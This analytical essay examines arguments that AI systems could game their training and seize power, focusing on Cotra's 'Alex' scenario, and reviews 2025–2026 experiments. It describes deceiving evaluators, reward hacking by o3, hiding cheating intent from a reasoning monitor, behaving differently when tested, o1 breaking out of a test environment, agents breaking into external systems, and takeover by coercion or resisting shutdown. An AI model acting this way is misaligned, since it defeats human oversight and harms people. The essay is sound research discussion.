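Her argument gives more reason to doubt that APS systems would be dangerous than to doubt the incentive to build them. She describes a future AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans strategically and forecasts business conditions, but never considers manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because it was not designed to behave that way. This system could fully meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, which does not require it to maximise anything.

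One could reply to Grace that the pressure grows with the difficulty of the task. A system can drive across a city by following familiar patterns, but one that achieves something no human has managed must find a method humans have not found, which Grace's robot could not do. Still, a new method need not involve seizing power, and a company could reject the ones that do if it recognised them in time.

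Grace also pointed out that nobody had measured these forces. Someone can argue that a pressure exists without knowing how strong it is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take. She described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and companies easily keep agency out of them.

### What developers built in 2025 and 2026

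Companies went on to build agents in earnest. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents, so making them is good business. The move to agents weakens Carlsmith's third reason for doubt, that existing AI mostly lacked the properties. It also fits Grace's idea of moderate goal-directedness better than her scenario of little demand for agents.

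In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They then estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, this length was about 50 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

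The measure has limits. A model with a 50-minute horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR found that the horizon for 80% reliability was about five times shorter. Computers can score most of the tasks automatically, which is rarely true of office work. The horizon is based on how long a person would need, so it does not show how long the agent can work without help. It also does not directly measure planning, because an agent might complete a long task by fixing one error after another, without the plan that a person would need.

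Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a big program from one programming language to another. Changes to one part of the program affect many others, so it helps to choose them with their consequences in mind. An agent that does this is planning, at least by Carlsmith's low standard. But the old program is a detailed guide to what the new one should do, and the agent can split much of the job into short translations. Even with a job this large, you couldn't tell from the finished program how much of the planning the agent did and how much came from the engineer.

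A job requires more planning when many agents share it. Suppose a team of agents rewrites a long mathematical proof in a formal language, writing out every step so that a computer can check it. Someone has to decide which intermediate results to prove, in what order, and which agent should work on each. To the extent that the agents decide this, the team is planning. Carlsmith's automated chief executive also divides up the work, but among narrow modules that need not plan on their own, whereas each member of this team is an agent.

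Neither job requires strategic awareness. An agent can translate code or formalise a proof without considering what would happen if it gained power over people. A general-purpose model may have learned a lot about companies, governments and computers in training, but it would have little reason to use that knowledge when planning these jobs. If Anyone Builds It describes a real case that comes closer to strategic awareness, in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The model recognised that access it was not meant to have would help it finish the task. This is a small step towards strategic awareness, but it involved control of a computer system, not of people.

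Demand for agents that can do jobs with a definite end is only weak evidence against Drexler, because people can hand over such work and still decide what is worth doing. If an AI system ran a company and set its strategy, and no one could overrule it in practice, that would be much stronger evidence that people are willing to give up the decisions he expects them to keep.

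## Why does Cotra expect training on long tasks to produce planners that game their training?

Cotra expects planning to come mainly from reinforcement learning, the last stage of Alex's training, because prediction and imitation do not reward Alex for reaching a goal. Magma would design some of the tasks to encourage long-range planning.

The variety of the tasks also matters. A model can do well on a narrow set of tasks with a few fixed habits, but when the tasks keep changing and many contain tricks, Cotra thinks it will probably do better by working out each time how to earn a high reward. Training that makes Alex a more adaptable scientist could therefore also teach it to think about what its evaluators reward.

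### Long episodes

One episode might cover a whole research project, from noticing something odd to running experiments and writing the paper. Cotra thinks such tasks could take many millions of steps, each as small as a single keystroke.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, which is at most 1, for every step between it and the present. A reward *n* steps away therefore has weight γⁿ. Cotra does not choose a value for γ, but in long episodes small differences in γ greatly change the weight of late rewards.

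Suppose the only reward is a million steps away. If γ is 0.999999, the reward keeps about 37% of its weight. If γ is 0.999, it keeps almost none, and even a reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 37%. At two keystrokes a second, a million steps is about 139 hours of typing and a thousand steps is about eight minutes. A developer who wants a model to complete projects lasting weeks therefore has to keep γ very close to 1 or reward progress along the way.

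Long episodes also require the model to remember things usefully over many steps. Cotra imagines a database in which Alex stores and looks up its experiences, and which Magma wipes at the start of each episode. She compares Alex at that point to a newborn clone with inherited predispositions but no experience of life. Alex can also leave itself notes on the computer. Her argument does not depend on the exact design of the memory. She adds in a footnote that breaking long episodes into shorter chunks might reduce the risk that a model comes to seek power.

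In his 2021 report, Carlsmith considered whether developers could make AI safer by giving it myopic objectives, which concern only the near future. He saw two pressures against this. People want AI to do long-term work, and developers may train it on tasks with many sequential steps. Magma faces both pressures. Still, an AI can work on a six-month project without caring what happens afterwards. The two pressures favour objectives that extend to the end of the job, which may or may not be long enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

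### Why gaming the training pays

Alex can only game its training if it understands how the training works, and Cotra thinks it could hardly avoid learning this. Human ratings reveal a lot about what the raters value and overlook. Evaluators would probably tell Alex that it is a machine learning model, to make it a better assistant. Magma also wants Alex to automate machine learning research, which includes designing rewards for models like itself. Hiding all this would destroy much of Alex's commercial value.

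Cotra then imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by lying about the discovery, or at least softening it, than by reporting it plainly. Magma's evaluators would also have mistaken beliefs. Alex could also exploit what they fail to notice, for example by improving a supply chain's day-to-day efficiency while making it more likely to fail in a rare crisis.

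A model that plays the training game can be honest when honesty gets the most reward and deceive its evaluators when deceit gets more. If deceit increases the reward by *g* on a fraction *p* of tasks, this model averages *pg* more reward per task than one that is always honest. The two get equal reward only if *p* is zero, and Cotra points out that even then we would not know which one training would produce. This comparison assumes that Alex can tell when deceit will increase its reward. If Alex often misjudged this, penalties could cancel out the gain.

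Ordinary safety measures would make *p* smaller, but Cotra doubts they would bring it to zero. If the Church had its best scholars do the rating, Alex would learn to please the scholars. Magma could plant opportunities to cheat and penalise Alex for taking them, which would make Alex more careful. But if Alex found a security flaw that no human knew enough to recognise, it could be fairly confident that the flaw was not a trap.

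Cotra thinks a consistent difference in reward would probably outweigh the effects that some researchers hope will keep a model honest. They hope that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, favours honesty because it is simpler than deceit, or that a model will keep moral lessons it learned early on. Experiments could change her mind if, for example, researchers showed that a model can recognise red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. They would need many such successes in different areas to show that they understood how gradient descent departs from what the rewards favour.

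### Two routes to takeover

Cotra expects all this to do limited damage in the laboratory, since people flatter and mislead their bosses too. The danger comes when Magma releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, and their research leads to more copies and more capable ones. The copies' supervisors soon understand as little as someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the years to 2022. They can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising.

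Alex might keep seeking reward. Humans would never give it the maximum all the time, because training only works if some actions earn more than others. Once Alex was powerful enough, it could get more reward by taking control of the rewards itself. It might seize the data centre that stores its scores, coerce the people who enter them, or feed its supervisors false records. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising well, since it would be applying what it learned in training to a new situation.

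Alternatively, training might leave Alex with other aims. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but humans ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Alex might end up with a mixture of drives that helped it earn reward early in training. Cotra argues that whatever Alex wanted, it would probably be better able to get it if humans could not retrain it or shut it down.

Alex might want to help people, which Cotra thinks is perhaps more likely than a random aim because helpfulness earns reward early on. But a helpful Alex would also have had to play the training game to succeed, so Magma could not tell it apart from an Alex with other aims by its behaviour in the laboratory.

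If Magma caught Alex in an early attempt to gain control, the easiest response would be to give the attempt a large negative reward and train against similar behaviour. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour Magma can detect. However, it would teach Alex to avoid actions that humans could later discover and punish, which would not include a successful coup, because nobody could lower the reward afterwards. The penalties would therefore favour models that wait until they are likely to succeed, and leave Magma with fewer warning signs.

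### Her probabilities

Cotra concludes in her essay that a takeover is more likely than not if her three assumptions hold. In a comment, she put her own probability of "doom from AI" at "something like 25%". This figure is not conditional on those assumptions, so it accounts for the possibility that companies will be more careful than Magma.

The essay also puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years of July 2022 at more than 5%. This was a lower bound, meant to show that the Magma scenario was worth taking seriously. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave higher estimates of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had estimated 15% by 2036.

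One reason for the change was that she no longer thought long-horizon training was necessary. She had assumed that transformative AI would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Training a model to do this seemed to require examples that each took a long time to complete. Her median estimate was several hours of the model's own time. By 2022 she thought automating AI research might be enough, and that models trained mainly on short tasks, such as writing code, could do it.

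This weakens the case that the first transformative AI will resemble Alex. If short tasks are enough to automate AI research, companies have less reason to train on million-step episodes. Cotra thought fairly uncreative systems that work on short timescales might make rapid progress on AI safety before more dangerous ones arrive. But the same systems could help build the dangerous ones sooner.

Cotra's forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too slow. In her 2020 model, she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that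 this already felt much too conservative, since a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours.

In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would by then have permanently lost control of some group of AI systems. In November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. *Crunch time is now more than ever*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), quotes her as calling the evidence the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her extrapolation is about capabilities, and does not by itself change her estimate of how likely a very capable model is to seize control.

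### Would Alex care about anything after the episode?

Alex's training rewards it only for what it achieves within an episode. If it wanted only a high score for the current episode, it would gain nothing from controlling its rewards after the episode ended. It might seize control of its score if it could do so in time, but, like Carlsmith's coffee-fetching AI, it would have no use for a slower takeover.

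In a comment on Cotra's essay, Peter McCluskey said he expected it to be easier to train Alex to care about near-term results, especially if Magma was in a hurry. Cotra replied that companies would probably revise rewards later by default. Even if an episode lasted only an hour, Magma could give a provisional reward immediately and change it once it knew how the work had turned out. This would train Alex to think further ahead without slowing its training.

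Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with many of the essay's main arguments, added that if rewards could be revised later, even an AI on a short task would have a reason to care about the future. It might want to raise all its past rewards to the maximum. It might also help other AI systems take over, in case they would lower its rewards if they won without it.

Revising rewards trains Alex to look further ahead, but only six months ahead if Magma finalises every score within that time. Shulman's scenario also requires Alex to care about the recorded score itself. Alex might instead learn to do work that people will still be happy with in six months, which would usually earn the same score.

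Another commenter suggested something similar, and Cotra answered that training would strengthen the motive to earn reward whenever that conflicted with pleasing people. Her argument depends on Alex facing such conflicts during training and sometimes choosing the reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that the model need not come to want reward itself. Suppose a bookkeeping model earns reward when its accounts balance. Training could make it better at finding mismatched entries, and it might come to care about balanced accounts without caring about the reward. In the comments on Cotra's essay, Turner pointed out that neuroscientists know they could get more reward by stimulating their own brains, but don't.

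Cotra replied that she was agnostic about whether AI would value reward for its own sake. Her claim was that gradient descent would favour a model that works out how to earn the most reward over one that always does the nice thing, whatever the model's motives. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that Alex would play the training game, but not of the further claim that it would keep pursuing reward once it was powerful enough to take over.

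Cotra's argument therefore depends more on the other route, in which Alex has different aims, but she says little about why those aims would be ambitious. For example, she says training might produce a drive to perform certain tasks quickly and efficiently. A model with only that drive has little reason to want control of the world. She suggests that such drives could be the "seeds" of ambitious goals, depending on the biases of gradient descent or neural networks, but does not explain why those biases would favour ambition.

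Cotra's account of how a long-term aim could survive training does not explain where the aim came from. A model that already had such an aim would have a reason to earn high rewards, because this would make future models more likely to resemble it.

### Experiments on reward gaming and test awareness

In 2022, Cotra thought she could learn little from experiments, because models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. Later models have enough of both for researchers to test parts of her argument.

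METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, sometimes tried to get high scores by cheating. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of open-ended AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program and instead retrieved the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. This supports Cotra's claim that a model can knowingly go against what people want to get a better score, but it does not show that o3 wanted anything beyond the task.

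In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat with tricks such as making a program quit before the tests could fail. A second model caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's written reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but often stopped writing down that it meant to. This supports Cotra's claim that penalties can select for concealment. It is weaker evidence that they select for patience, because the model was hiding its cheating on the current task rather than waiting for a better opportunity.

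Awareness of being tested can also change how models behave. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained o3 to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from o3 recognising the tests. The study supports Cotra's claim that situational awareness makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it does not show that o3 behaved well in order to gain power later.

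Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively suggests that current models misbehave because they try to appear successful on many kinds of task. On this account, they do so mostly because of a jumble of motives that worked well in training, without a coherent hidden goal or an intention to sabotage. This fits both a mild form of the training game and Turner's view that training strengthens particular ways of acting without making reward the goal.

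Even so, the effects can reach outside a test. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 to gather information about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. Cotra noted that after a series of incidents that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Neither company was therefore behaving exactly like Magma.

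None of these findings shows whether a model would take over if it could. Cotra argued in 2022 that no simple experiment could settle this, because developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take over, and a capable model might recognise a fake one. For example, it could wait to take over until someone had factored an extremely large number, which will probably happen eventually but would cost too much for developers to do just to make a test convincing.
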